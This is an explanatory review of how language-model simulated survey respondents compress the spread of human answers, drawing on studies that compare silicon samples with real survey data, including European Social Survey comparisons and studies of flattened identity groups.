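# Variance compression in language-model simulations of long-term outcomes

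## What simulated respondents are and how their spread is measured

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers questions as if it were a particular person. A researcher describes the person in the prompt, adds a survey question, and records the model's output as that person's answer. Researchers use this method partly because a batch of model calls takes minutes, while a survey can take months. A model can also produce answers about experiences that few people have had for long. Most of the work so far concerns political and social attitudes, but some researchers now use models to simulate months of life with an AI tutor or an AI companion, a chatbot people talk to for friendship or comfort.

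Simulated answers tend to vary less than the answers of the people they represent, a problem called variance compression. This may not matter for estimating a country's average opinion. It matters much more for predicting how different people will look back on ten years with an AI companion, because the simulation could get the average right but miss a minority who ended up badly hurt.

### From a persona to an answer

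Researchers usually build the persona, the description in the prompt, from a real survey participant's record. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the recorded traits of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, into short first-person texts ("Politically, I am a strong Republican"). For the voting questions, the text ended with "In 2016, I voted for", and OpenAI's model GPT-3 supplied probabilities for the next words. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) used the same survey but addressed the model in the second person. They gave it the year and the person's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party and interest in politics, then asked it to rate 16 social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

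Language models normally generate answers partly at random. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

Argyle's team named the method silicon sampling and gave it a formula. If V is a vote and B a person's background, then

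P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

The survey supplies P(B), the true mix of backgrounds in the population, and the model supplies P(V | B), the chance of each vote for a person with that background. Using the survey's mix corrects one known defect of language models, which learned from an internet whose users are not representative of the electorate. It does not correct P(V | B), so if the model makes everyone with the same background vote alike, a perfectly representative set of personas will not fix that.

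A user simulation extends the procedure from one answer to a series of conversations. One model receives a persona and a scenario and writes the user's messages, the chatbot under study replies, and the exchange continues for as many sessions as the researcher wants. The researcher can give the simulated user a questionnaire after any session. Each round of questions is called a wave, as in human studies that survey the same people repeatedly, and one respondent's answers across waves form a trajectory.

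The months between sessions exist only as text. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a user who hints at depression. Ten hints in one conversation may mean the user is exploring a topic, while one hint a week for ten weeks may mean the user is in trouble. The two transcripts can be about equally long, and language models often reason badly about elapsed time even when given the dates.

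### Why simulate years at all

Mitchell and colleagues compare simulation with randomized trials and field studies. Randomized trials can isolate the effect of one feature of a chatbot, such as flattery, because chance decides who gets which version. The trials they cite lasted three to twelve weeks. Participants drop out of longer ones, and people who know that researchers are reading their chats may behave differently. Field studies cover ordinary use, so they are more natural and much larger. However, they cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of everything else in a user's life, and companies keep most of the data private.

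Neither method can provide much evidence about the fifth year of companionship with a chatbot. Chatbots of the current kind have been on the market only since late 2022, and no cohort has yet grown up with an AI tutor. Researchers who suspect that a certain kind of chatbot encourages delusions also cannot ethically assign real people to use it for years, whereas they would not be responsible in the same way for harm to a simulated user.

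Mitchell's team also lists the weaknesses of simulations. Most current simulators cover only a few sessions, and over longer spans the stories become unrealistic. Personas built from demographic profiles bring out stereotypes. Simulations also cannot reveal risks that are absent from the training data. That last weakness is awkward because the newness of the experience is both the main reason to simulate it and a reason to distrust the result. Simulation may still be the only method available for some of these questions, but that is not evidence that its answers are right.

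### The first comparisons with real surveys

Early results were encouraging. Argyle and colleagues reported that GPT-3 gave an average probability of 0.391 for a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 0.404 in the human survey. For Donald Trump, the figures were 0.432 and 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 and 0.412 in 2020. When they assigned each simulated voter to the candidate with the higher GPT-3 probability, the vote agreed with the matching person's in 85 to 89% of cases. They also measured how strongly pairs of survey answers go together, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. The simulated and human values differed by only 0.026 on average.

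Vote choice is an easy test of spread because the personas included party and ideology, which together nearly determine how real Americans vote. Agreement between simulated and actual votes reached 97% for strong partisans. For pure independents, whose votes the persona hardly predicts, it was between 53% and 62%, close to chance. The paper makes the fair point that political scientists also find this group hard to predict. But independents who share the same description really do vote differently from one another, so they are the group in which to look for missing variety.

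Bisbee and colleagues compared the spread of simulated and human answers directly, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, to generate 30 simulated respondents for each of 7,530 real ones. The simulated averages were tolerably accurate. Each fell within one standard deviation (SD) of the human average, a generous criterion on a 100-point scale, and the ranking of the groups was mostly preserved. The SD is the usual measure of how far answers typically lie from their average, and the variance is its square. The simulation did not reproduce the human spread. On affective polarization, the gap between a partisan's rating of their own side and of the other, the SD was 16.1 in the simulation and 31.4 among humans, so the simulated answers had about a quarter of the human variance.

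They calculated how many respondents a researcher planning a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting that polarization has risen since 2012. The answer was 129 based on the human data but only 16 based on the simulated data, because the simulated rise is larger (12.5 points instead of 7.8) and the simulated respondents are more alike. They calculated these spreads from a single simulated answer per person, so the narrower spread does not come from averaging the 30 answers simulated for each person.

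The prompt also mattered, since a first-person version exaggerated polarization less but had larger errors overall. The original team has become more cautious too. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ask political and social scientists to validate model output before drawing inferences from it.

### Splitting the spread in two

There is something odd in Bisbee's results. The simulated population varied too little, yet its Democrats and Republicans stood too far apart, often by 10 to 20 points on the thermometer. Both can be true at once, and the law of total variance shows how. Sort people into groups G and let Y be their answers. Then

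Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G]).

The first term is the within-group variance, which measures how much members of the same group differ from one another, averaged over the groups. The second is the between-group variance, which is the variance of the group averages. Eta-squared is the second term's share of the total variance. It is 0 if every group has the same average answer and 1 if answers differ between groups but not within them.

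If two groups of equal size answer a question on a ten-point scale, the variance between their average answers is the square of half the difference between those averages.

| | Group averages | SD within groups | Variance within | Variance between | Total variance | Group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4 and 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Simulation A | 3.5 and 6.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 69% |
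| Simulation B | 4.8 and 5.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Simulation C | 4 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

All three simulations are compressed, but A exaggerates the difference between the groups and B almost erases it. A company using A to choose which users to protect would see a sharp divide that is partly false. If it used B, it would see no reason to treat the groups differently. It could not tell from the overall variance alone which mistake a simulation was making.

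Authors use "flattening" to mean either the loss of variety within a group or the shrinking of differences between groups, which makes the literature confusing on this point. B is flattened in both senses, and A only within its groups.

Simulation C is there as a warning about the group share. Its group averages match the human ones exactly, yet the share rises from 20% to 50%, simply because the people inside each group have become more alike. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, subtract the human share from the model's share and call the result a stereotyping index. On that index C scores +0.30 although it moves no group average at all. The index does register something real, namely that identity predicts answers too well in C, but a reader could easily take it for a widened gap. (Chen's team also measure the gaps directly.)

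One remedy is to divide the group part by the human variance. A then gets 2.25/5, or 45%, compared with 20% for humans, while C stays at 20%. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) matched simulated respondents one to one with real Europeans and reported the persona's influence both ways. They found that the persona explains more of the simulated answers than of real people's answers, a pattern they call over-determination.

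Groups can be defined as narrowly as one likes, down to everyone who shares the same full profile. The average answer in such a group is the conditional mean for that profile, and the difference between one person's answer and that mean is the individual residual. The residual contains noise as well as whatever the profile leaves out, such as temperament and personal history. Psychometricians write an observed score as a true score plus measurement error, and Suchecki and Florès point to a related theory that a survey answer depends on whatever considerations come to mind at that moment.

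So part of the human spread is noise that a simulation might reasonably leave out. If 1 of the 4 units of within-group variance in the example is noise of this kind, a simulation that captured everyone's settled opinion perfectly would have a total variance of 4 and look slightly compressed beside the survey's 5. This is a reason not to treat the raw human variance as the target, but noise of this size is too small to explain why a simulation like B has lost four fifths of the total.

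### A forecast is not a draw

Suppose someone has to guess a person's answer knowing only which group the person belongs to. The group average minimizes expected squared error, so the best guesses in the example are 4 for everyone in one group and 6 for everyone in the other. These guesses have a variance of 1, while the answers have a variance of 5. By the law of total variance, the variance of correct point forecasts equals the between-group term alone, so even correct point forecasts vary less than the outcomes unless the profile fully determines the outcome.

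The forecasts' narrow spread becomes an error when someone reads them as a population. For example, the forecasts suggest that nobody will answer below 2, but the true share is about 9% if human answers follow a bell curve within each group.

That question requires random draws, which assign each person an answer picked at random from those given by people with the same profile. Draws restore the spread, but they are worse guesses about the individual. In the example, the expected squared error is 4 for the group average and 8 for a draw, because the draw adds its own randomness to the person's. A single answer per person cannot both be the best guess and reproduce the population's spread.

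Argyle and colleagues treated simulated answers as random draws. They expected the overall distributions of simulated and human answers to match in a large enough sample, but they did not expect each simulated answer to match that of the individual behind the persona, because the software picks tokens at random. When they counted individual votes, however, they assigned each simulated voter to the more likely candidate, which made each vote a forecast rather than a draw. If every member of some group had a 60% chance of voting Republican, this rule would record a unanimous Republican vote.

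In practice, repeated runs of a persona prompt may not behave like draws from a distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 100 combinations of a persona and an opinion question, and ran each one 50 times at a temperature of 1. In 57% of the combinations, the model returned the same answer all 50 times. In a related test without personas, they asked the model what share of the public would choose each option. That single request cut the error against the real survey by more than half. The model's direct estimates reflected the variety in public opinion much better than its simulated answers did.

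A persona answer of this sort is closer to a forecast than to a draw, and Suchecki and Florès reach a similar view from different evidence. The forecast can still be wrong. Simulation A gives group averages of 3.5 and 6.5 when the true averages are 4 and 6, which is an error whether the answers are read as forecasts or as draws. The argument that forecasts should be narrow can justify missing variety among people with the same profile, but not wrong averages.

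*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compares two ways of turning the same model outputs into answers. The outputs came from "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of text. Fourteen such models received the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and a 68-item questionnaire about their work. Rounding each expected score to the nearest scale point gave the typical item an SD between 0.24 and 0.59 times the human SD. Drawing an answer at random from the same probabilities brought the distribution of answers to each item much closer to the human distribution, for every model.

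Real employees who agree with one statement about their engagement tend to agree with the next, but drawing each answer separately weakened these correlations in every model. For seven of the fourteen models, the match with the human pattern of correlations fell by more than half. The answers to each item were still plausible as a group, but each simulated respondent's combination of answers no longer resembled a real person's. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė add that an analyst who picks the method after seeing the scores can choose which property of the sample to sacrifice. They connect this with a wider problem that *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines by varying the model, the temperature and the amount of demographic detail used to generate a silicon sample.

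### Spread over time

When the same people answer in several waves, a simulation can have the right spread at every wave and still get every person's path over time wrong. The simplest check is test-retest reliability, which is how closely respondents' answers agree when they answer the same question twice, too soon for much to have changed. If 1 of the 5 units of variance among the humans in the example is momentary noise, as assumed earlier, the other 4 are stable, so the correlation between the two rounds is 4/5, or 0.8.

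A simulation that repeats its answers exactly has a retest correlation of 1.0, which is too steady, even though it may look like an excellent result. A simulation that makes a fresh draw from the group's distribution each time gets the spread right in both rounds, but its retest correlation is only 0.2 because only group membership carries over between rounds. A simulated respondent could love their companion in March and regret it in April without any reason for the change.

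People also change over time, and the average can hide this entirely if some rise as others fall. A long-term forecast most needs the size of the differences between people in their rate of change. Suppose the average rating of an AI companion stays level for four years, while individual rates of change have an SD of half a point a year and are unrelated to where people started. After four years, those differences add (0.5 × 4)² = 4 to the variance, raising it from 5 to 9. Someone whose rate is two SDs below the average has lost four points. A simulation that moves everyone at the same rate would match the humans perfectly at the start and have the right average at the end, but its variance would still be 5 and nobody in it would have lost four points.

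Simulations can also produce too much spread. Mitchell and colleagues note that simulators struggle to keep a persona consistent while letting the person's circumstances and goals change realistically. Persona drift adds spread between waves, which can resemble the spread seen in human data. A realistic total variance in the last wave is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the individual trajectories are also realistic.

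The difference between forecasts and draws also grows with the length of the forecast. A forecaster has less useful information ten years before an answer is given than one year before, so correct point forecasts of the same answers should vary less from person to person when they are made earlier. If a model puts nearly every user's year-ten verdict close to 6, that may be a sensible best guess for each user, but it is no reason to think the users will agree with one another.

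## Real Europeans and their simulated counterparts

Testing whether simulated answers behave like forecasts or like draws requires a real person to compare with each persona. Suchecki and Florès took 14,000 people from Round 11 of the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and built a simulated respondent for each person. They then compared the simulated answers to 15 attitude questions with the person's own.

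Each persona listed 31 recorded facts: the person's country, nine circumstances such as age, schooling, health and how well they managed on their income, and 21 ratings of personal values ("Caring for nature and the environment: Like me"). Two lightweight models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, answered the 15 questions, which covered trust, politics, immigration, redistribution, authority, climate change, religion and life satisfaction. None of these questions appeared in the persona. Each call contained one question and no earlier answers, so a simulated respondent could not use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

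### Too much persona and too little of everything else

Suchecki and Florès fitted the same regression separately to the human answers, Gemini's and GPT-5-mini's, using the 31 attributes as predictors. On respondents left out of the fitting, the R², or share of variance predicted, was 0.192 for the humans, 0.695 for Gemini and 0.731 for GPT-5-mini.

Suchecki and Florès also measured the persona's part in units of human variance, so that compression could not inflate it:

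persona's part = R² × (variance of simulated answers / variance of human answers).

On this scale, the persona accounts for 0.617 in Gemini and 0.468 in GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.192 in humans. The same facts influence the models two to three times as much as they influence real people, which is what the paper's title calls over-determination.

The residual variance can be calculated from these figures. Dividing the persona's part by R² gives the total variance, which is 0.617/0.695, or about 0.89 of the human value, for Gemini and 0.468/0.731, or about 0.64, for GPT-5-mini. Subtracting the persona's part leaves residuals of about 0.27 and 0.17, compared with 0.81 for humans. The paper reports slightly lower totals of 0.872 and 0.615, with residuals of 0.255 and 0.147. They differ because all of these numbers are averages over 15 questions, and dividing one average by another does not give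 the average of the quotients. By the paper's figures, Gemini keeps about a third of the human residual and GPT-5-mini less than a fifth.

Gemini's total of 87% is fairly close to the real level only because the model exaggerates differences between profiles, which makes up for much of the variety lost among people with similar profiles.

Perfect draws would reproduce the human split of 0.19 persona variance and 0.81 residual, while perfect point forecasts would keep the 0.19 and have no residual. Both models have far too little residual for draws and far too much persona variance for forecasts. Gemini's residual is small partly because it ran at temperature zero, but the temperature does not explain why differences between personas came out three times too large.

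The results also differ widely between questions, which the averages don't show. Each pair of numbers below gives the persona's part and then the residual, in units of human variance.

| Question | Humans | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 0.19 + 0.81 | 0.62 + 0.26 | 0.47 + 0.15 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.22 + 0.78 | 0.83 + 0.07 | 0.41 + 0.05 |
| Most people can be trusted | 0.17 + 0.83 | 1.21 + 0.62 | 0.54 + 0.21 |
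| Children should learn obedience | 0.23 + 0.77 | 1.22 + 0.35 | 1.22 + 0.28 |
| Interest in politics | 0.21 + 0.79 | 0.10 + 0.13 | 0.05 + 0.08 |

On trust, the persona part of Gemini's variance alone exceeds the entire human variance. On interest in politics, GPT-5-mini's answers varied less than those of the real people. It answered "Quite interested" for 89% of personas, while 33% of the real people did. A fifth of the real people said they were not at all interested, an answer the models almost never gave. The total variance ranges from 13% to 183% of the human value, depending on the question and the model, but the residual is too small on every question for both models.

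Life satisfaction is the question most like asking users how an experience turned out for them. Both models got the average right to within a tenth of a human SD, but GPT-5-mini's residual was only about a fifteenth of the human one.

### Near the profile, far from the person

The regression fitted to human answers also estimates each person's conditional mean. This estimate correlates at 0.44 with real answers, 0.59 with Gemini's and 0.55 with GPT-5-mini's. The models' answers correlate with those of the matched person at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, so the regression predicts individuals better than either model does from the same 31 facts.

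Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because the models have no information about the person beyond the persona. If a simulated answer is related to the person's real answer only through the conditional mean, the correlation between the two should be roughly the product of each one's correlation with that mean. That gives 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, which is nearly all of the correlation Suchecki and Florès observed.

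The paper concludes that the models answer closer to the conditional mean than real people do. The measure is the mean squared distance from that mean, in units of human variance. It is 0.808 for real people, 0.829 for Gemini and 0.773 for GPT-5-mini. The models' values are this high because the average simulated answer was off by about half a human SD on a typical question. Correcting each question's average lowers them to 0.587 for Gemini and 0.434 for GPT-5-mini.

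This is a low standard, though. The correlations and slopes in the paper imply that the conditional mean has a variance of about 0.2, so giving every person the average human answer would score about 0.2 and beat both models. By the same calculation, this rule beats Gemini on all 15 questions and GPT-5-mini on 12. GPT-5-mini clearly beats it only on life satisfaction, scoring 0.14 against about 0.25. On most questions, the models seem to give the typical answer for their own version of the profile, which only partly matches the human pattern.

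The simulated answers also hang together too tightly. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, an estimate of how many independent patterns a set of answers contains. For n questions it equals

n² / Σ r²,

where the sum runs over the squared correlations of every question with every question, itself included. With 15 questions the result is 15 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. It was 9.67 for humans, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. In terms of correlations, two answers from the same person typically correlate at about 0.2 among the humans and somewhat under 0.4 in the simulations. A simulated European who trusts strangers is more predictable on immigration or climate than a real one.

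### Asking the same question again

Asking each persona the same question more than once recovered little of the missing variety. Suchecki and Florès put every question to GPT-5-mini three times for 1,000 of the personas, in separate calls. Any two of a persona's answers to the same question were identical 70.5% of the time. The variance between repeated calls was 0.098 of the human variance, or 12% of the human residual, and for life satisfaction it was 4.5% of the residual.

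A researcher could add more randomness until the simulated answers varied as much as the real ones, but the differences between simulated people would not last beyond the call, because each call is a fresh draw. Averaging many calls does not help either, since it removes the random part and leaves a steadier version of the model's answer for that profile. The prompt contains no information that could produce lasting differences between people with the same profile.

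### Hiding the strongest cues

To see which attributes mattered, Suchecki and Florès divided each regression's R² among the 31 attributes. They used Shapley decomposition, which averages how much an attribute adds to R² over many orders of entering them.

Among humans, country was the best predictor on 12 of the 15 questions. The models' answers depended more on values, especially values that resemble the question. "Doing what is told and following rules" accounted for 67% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers about teaching children obedience, but only 10% of that of the human answers. Caring for nature accounted for 62% on the question about personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% among humans.

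They then withheld the three most important attributes for each question and had GPT-5-mini answer again for 1,000 personas. The persona's part fell by about half, from 0.427 to 0.230. Keeping the three lines but marking their values "Not Recorded" gave 0.219, so the shorter prompt did not cause the drop. The remaining attributes gained influence but replaced only 14 to 19% of what the withheld ones had contributed. In an earlier run that removed only the top attribute, the second-ranked one became the most important on 13 of 15 questions.

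More worryingly, the total variance fell from 0.613 to 0.428 when the description was made vaguer, while the residual hardly changed (0.19 before, 0.20 after). The most common answer's share rose from 45% to 55%. Hiding a fact about people does not make them more alike, so if the model had been drawing from the range of people who fit the description, a vaguer description should have moved variance from the persona's part into the residual and left the total unchanged.

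The effect was largest for life satisfaction. Without the lines on income, health and main activity, the variance fell from 0.52 to 0.09 of the human value, and 70% of the personas gave the same answer. The persona's part of the variance grew, however, on both immigration questions and on interest in politics. If other models behave similarly, the loss of variance is a problem for simulating new experiences. Nobody yet knows which facts about a person decide how ten years with an AI companion turn out, so personas will probably omit some of them, and the simulated users may agree with one another only because those facts are missing.

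### The model as a judge

Suchecki and Florès suggest thinking of the language model as a judge who estimates a stranger's answer from a few cues. They borrow psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which distinguishes how well a cue predicts something from how much weight the judge gives it. This comparison accounts for several results, because a judge who applies a rule consistently leaves little variation that the cues don't explain, may favor cues that sound relevant over cues that predict well, and turns to the next cue when the best one is missing. It also explains how a simulation can rank broad groups correctly but predict the individuals within them poorly.

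The "few cues" part is less convincing. By the paper's own count, the predictable part of the answers draws on the equivalent of about seven or eight equally important attributes in the models and six in humans. The models err more in how they weight attributes than in how many they use. Suchecki and Florès also cite the finding of another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, that simple rules applied consistently often outperform expert judgment. That comparison is too favorable to the models, because the simple rule here is the regression, which outperformed them.

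Prompt order may explain some of the weight on values. The values came last in every prompt, directly before the question, and Suchecki and Florès never varied the order. They present the judge as a description of the answers and make no claim about the computation inside the model.

### Could the missing part be noise?

If most of the human residual were measurement error, the models would be missing very little.

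Suchecki and Florès had no repeated answers from the Europeans, so they assumed a range of reliabilities. Dividing R² by the reliability estimates how predictable the answers would be without error. The human R² rises from 0.192 to 0.274 at a reliability of 0.7, and to 0.383 at 0.5. The same correction, using the agreement between repeated calls, raises GPT-5-mini's R² to 0.880. For the typical question, human reliability would have to be as low as 0.22 to close the gap with GPT-5-mini, which would mean that more than three quarters of the variance in human answers was error.

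Few survey questions are that unreliable. *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey* (Hout and Hastings, 2016) examined 293 questions from that long-running US survey. About 45% had a reliability above 0.70 and only 15 fell below 0.40, although subjective questions were generally less reliable than factual ones. *Measuring satisfaction with democracy* used experiments from the European Social Survey itself and found that error made up between 16% and 54% of the variance in answers to one attitude question, depending on the response scale, but even 54% would leave a wide gap between real and simulated respondents.

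The correction also applies to the residual. At a reliability of 0.7, measurement error accounts for 0.30 of the human variance, which leaves a stable residual of about 0.51. At a reliability of 0.5, the stable residual is 0.31. GPT-5-mini's residual is about 0.05 after removing the variation between repeated calls, so the stable human residual is still six to ten times as large as the model's.

The result on dimensions is less robust, and the contrast of ten dimensions with five is probably too strong. Suchecki and Florès treat reliability as separate from dimensionality, but measurement error weakens the correlations between questions and so makes human answers look more independent than they are. If the errors on different questions are unrelated, a reliability of 0.7 would lower the human figure from 9.67 to about 7, and a reliability of 0.5 would lower it to about 4.7, which is below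 the raw figure for either model. Correcting GPT-5-mini in the same way gives about 4.

### Other models and other surveys

These results come from two small models, one survey round and one English prompt, in which the model's assigned role was "consumer" even when the question was about politics. Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples, which the paper declares as a competing interest, though its main finding does not favor them.

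Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used the same survey round with two smaller open models and found that personas hardly influenced the simulated answers within a country. The answers were still compressed, with an SD about 0.6 times the human SD. Within countries, they correlated with the matched person's answers at 0.028 at best, while a regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210. In a repeated run, 95% of the variance within countries was random variation between runs. Simulated respondents are therefore not always over-determined. Over-determination may depend on a more capable model, or on personas that include values, which Wang's did not. Wang's prompts also mostly left the ends of number scales unlabelled, and labelling them improved the individual match somewhat.

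Larger models have not solved the problem in the tests so far. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole sets of answers to 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They divided real people's distance from their nearest simulated respondent by their distance from the nearest other real person, focusing on the people whom the simulation matched worst. A second human sample would score about 1. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37, while a simple statistical model fitted to the human answers and their correlations scored 1.04 and 1.09 on the two surveys. Stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, improved on some of these scores but never matched the statistical model. The comparison somewhat favors the statistical model because it had access to the real answers.

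A wider test gave a similar ranking. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and scored how well the simulated questionnaires reproduced the statistical properties of the human ones. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical model fitted only to other employees scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), even with full personas, GPT-4.1's answers explained only 4.4% of individuals' differences from the average answer to each question.

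## Simulated members of demographic groups

Researchers often give the model far fewer than 31 facts. The persona may be a single label, such as "a Black woman" or "a person with ADD or ADHD", and researchers treat the output as the opinion of someone in that group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared such output with answers from 3,200 people in the United States.

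Critics make three objections to using language models to simulate members of demographic groups. The first is misportrayal, in which the model answers as outsiders imagine the group. The second is flattening, in which answers vary too little within a group. The third is essentialising, which means treating identity as a fixed trait that causes a person's opinions.

The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender combined, age, or disability. The researchers prompted each model to speak from the perspective of a person with one of these identities. They asked what life is like for such a person in America, what the person thinks about issues such as immigration, and whether certain messages are toxic. For each question, they collected 100 free-text answers per identity from each model and from real members of the group. The four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two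 small open ones) date from 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

### Answering like an outsider

To test for misportrayal, the team also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to, such as a White participant writing as if they were Black. The team then checked whether each model's answers were closer to these imitations or to what real members wrote. They measured closeness in six ways, based on shared words, similarity of meaning and positions on a five-point scale. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question about life in America.

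The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, which gave 48 comparisons per identity, the counts were 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge or reword a message. It therefore depends on both the group and the question. The review *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) presents it as a general tendency, which goes further than these counts justify.

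The proposed cause is the training data. Online text rarely states who wrote it, and when a text mentions "the Asian person", the author may well be someone else. A demographic label in the prompt is therefore likely to elicit what people write about a group rather than what its members write. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision and dwelt on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

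Names might work better than labels, since names do accompany the text people write. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried eight names, including Darnell Pierre and Emily Miller. For Black men and women, the names often brought the answers closer to those of real members, though not all the way, and they helped less for White men and women. This supports the explanation, but the instruction also changed, from speaking from an identity's perspective to speaking "exactly like" the named person, which may account for some of the improvement.

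*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) found a related bias in how models rate groups. The study asked 193 people and five open models to rate 50 groups, each defined by several identities. The models rated marginalized groups, including Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and White heterosexual men more positively. The models stood in for people judging a group, so the study does not repeat the test of whether simulated members sound like real ones.

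### Too little variety inside the group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson measured variety in four ways:

- the share of an answer's words and word pairs that appear in fewer than 5% of the other answers;
- the average distance in meaning between two answers;
- the total variance of the answers' meanings;
- the number of points on a five-point scale that appear at least once in 100 answers.

All four models gave less varied answers than real group members did on nearly every measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo typically used only three of the five scale points. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often brought up the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while non-binary people also described disputes over who counts as non-binary.

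The scale-point measure is the weakest, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. A broader objection is that 100 real women differ in age, politics and much else, whereas the model received the same short label 100 times. The test is still a fair one of using a bare label to represent a group. It cannot show whether a fuller persona would restore the variety, but Suchecki and Florès found that even when personas included 31 facts, simulated people with similar profiles were too alike.

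Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, which pushed its count of unusual words above the human level, while the other three measures stayed below it.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found the same lack of variety by reading the models' answer probabilities directly. They built 395 personas from the combinations of sex, race, education and religion in the 2020 American National Election Studies and asked about abortion and unauthorized immigration. On abortion, GPT-4 gave a single answer more than 95% of the probability for 80% of the personas. Among real people, one answer was that dominant in 40% of the groups. On immigration, the figures were close to 100% for GPT-4 and 30% for people. The true gap is probably larger, because with 6,475 respondents spread over 395 groups, many groups had only a few members,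 who could easily agree by chance.

### Does training reward the typical answer?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute flattening to the way models are trained. A model learns to predict the next token, and its penalty, called cross-entropy, is smaller the more probability it gave to the token that actually came next. They argue that this penalty favors the most likely output and so discourages variety.

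Li and colleagues turn a similar idea into a proof. Suppose a share pᵢ of a group holds opinion i, and the model gives that opinion with probability qᵢ. The chance that the model's answer matches a random member's is

Σ pᵢqᵢ,

which can never exceed the largest pᵢ. The model reaches that maximum by always giving the most common opinion. If a group splits 60 to 40, always siding with the majority matches 60% of the time, while answering in a 60–40 ratio matches only 52% of the time.

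The proof is correct, but the match rate is not what cross-entropy measures. The expected cross-entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

which is lowest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. In the same group, the penalty (in natural logarithms) is 0.67 for a model that gives the true 60–40 split and 1.85 for one that puts 99% on the majority view. Predicting text should therefore preserve whatever variety the text contains. The proof better describes a model that someone has trained to give the one answer most likely to satisfy a user. Every model in both studies had gone through some instruction tuning, which makes that a more plausible cause of flattening than cross-entropy.

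Their explanation of misportrayal survives this objection, because a model that reproduced online text perfectly would also reproduce what outsiders write.

The models were also not especially good at finding the majority view. On abortion, with groups weighted by size, GPT-4's match rate was 0.49. Always giving each group's real majority answer would have scored 0.56, and random draws from each group's real answers would have scored 0.44. GPT-4 often assigned near-certainty to an answer that was not the most common one.

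### Identity as an explanation

The objection to essentialising is mainly ethical, but Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested one practical reason for using demographic labels. A designer might add them simply to collect a wider range of reactions to a product. The team compared the labels with political leanings, Myers-Briggs personality types, star signs and random personas a few sentences long.

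No model needed demographic labels to produce its widest range of answers. Random personas usually produced the most variety, and star signs also produced a lot in one model. It is evidently easy to make simulated answers more varied without making them more like real people's answers.

The models made members of the same group too similar. In a preliminary check, the team found that the models also exaggerated the differences between identities, even compared with the outsiders' imitations. Several later studies instead found that models understate the differences between groups.

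### Group differences that shrink

*AI as Respondent* (Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, presented in 2026) used experiments in which people rated short descriptions of families. The descriptions varied in features such as income, communication and respect in the community, so the ratings show which features people value. The human samples had 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States. Language models given personas based on real respondents mostly got the direction and ranking of the effects right, but they put too much weight on harmony and respect.

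The variance of the models' ratings was 1.1 to 2.1, between 42% and 88% of the variance of people's ratings (2.4 to 2.6). The simulations also showed smaller differences between subgroups and did not reproduce the contrast between men's and women's ratings. A researcher relying on them would see more agreement about the ideal family than there is.

In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) measured how much simulation shrank the differences between demographic groups on two US surveys, one about economic inequality and one about national identity. Each persona contained up to 15 demographic facts about a respondent and eight of that person's answers to other questions. The main comparison covered eleven open models and pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least five percentage points. In the median model, the typical simulated difference was about a fifth of the real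 one on both surveys. A statistical model fitted to human answers preserved 74% of the typical difference on one survey and 55% on the other.

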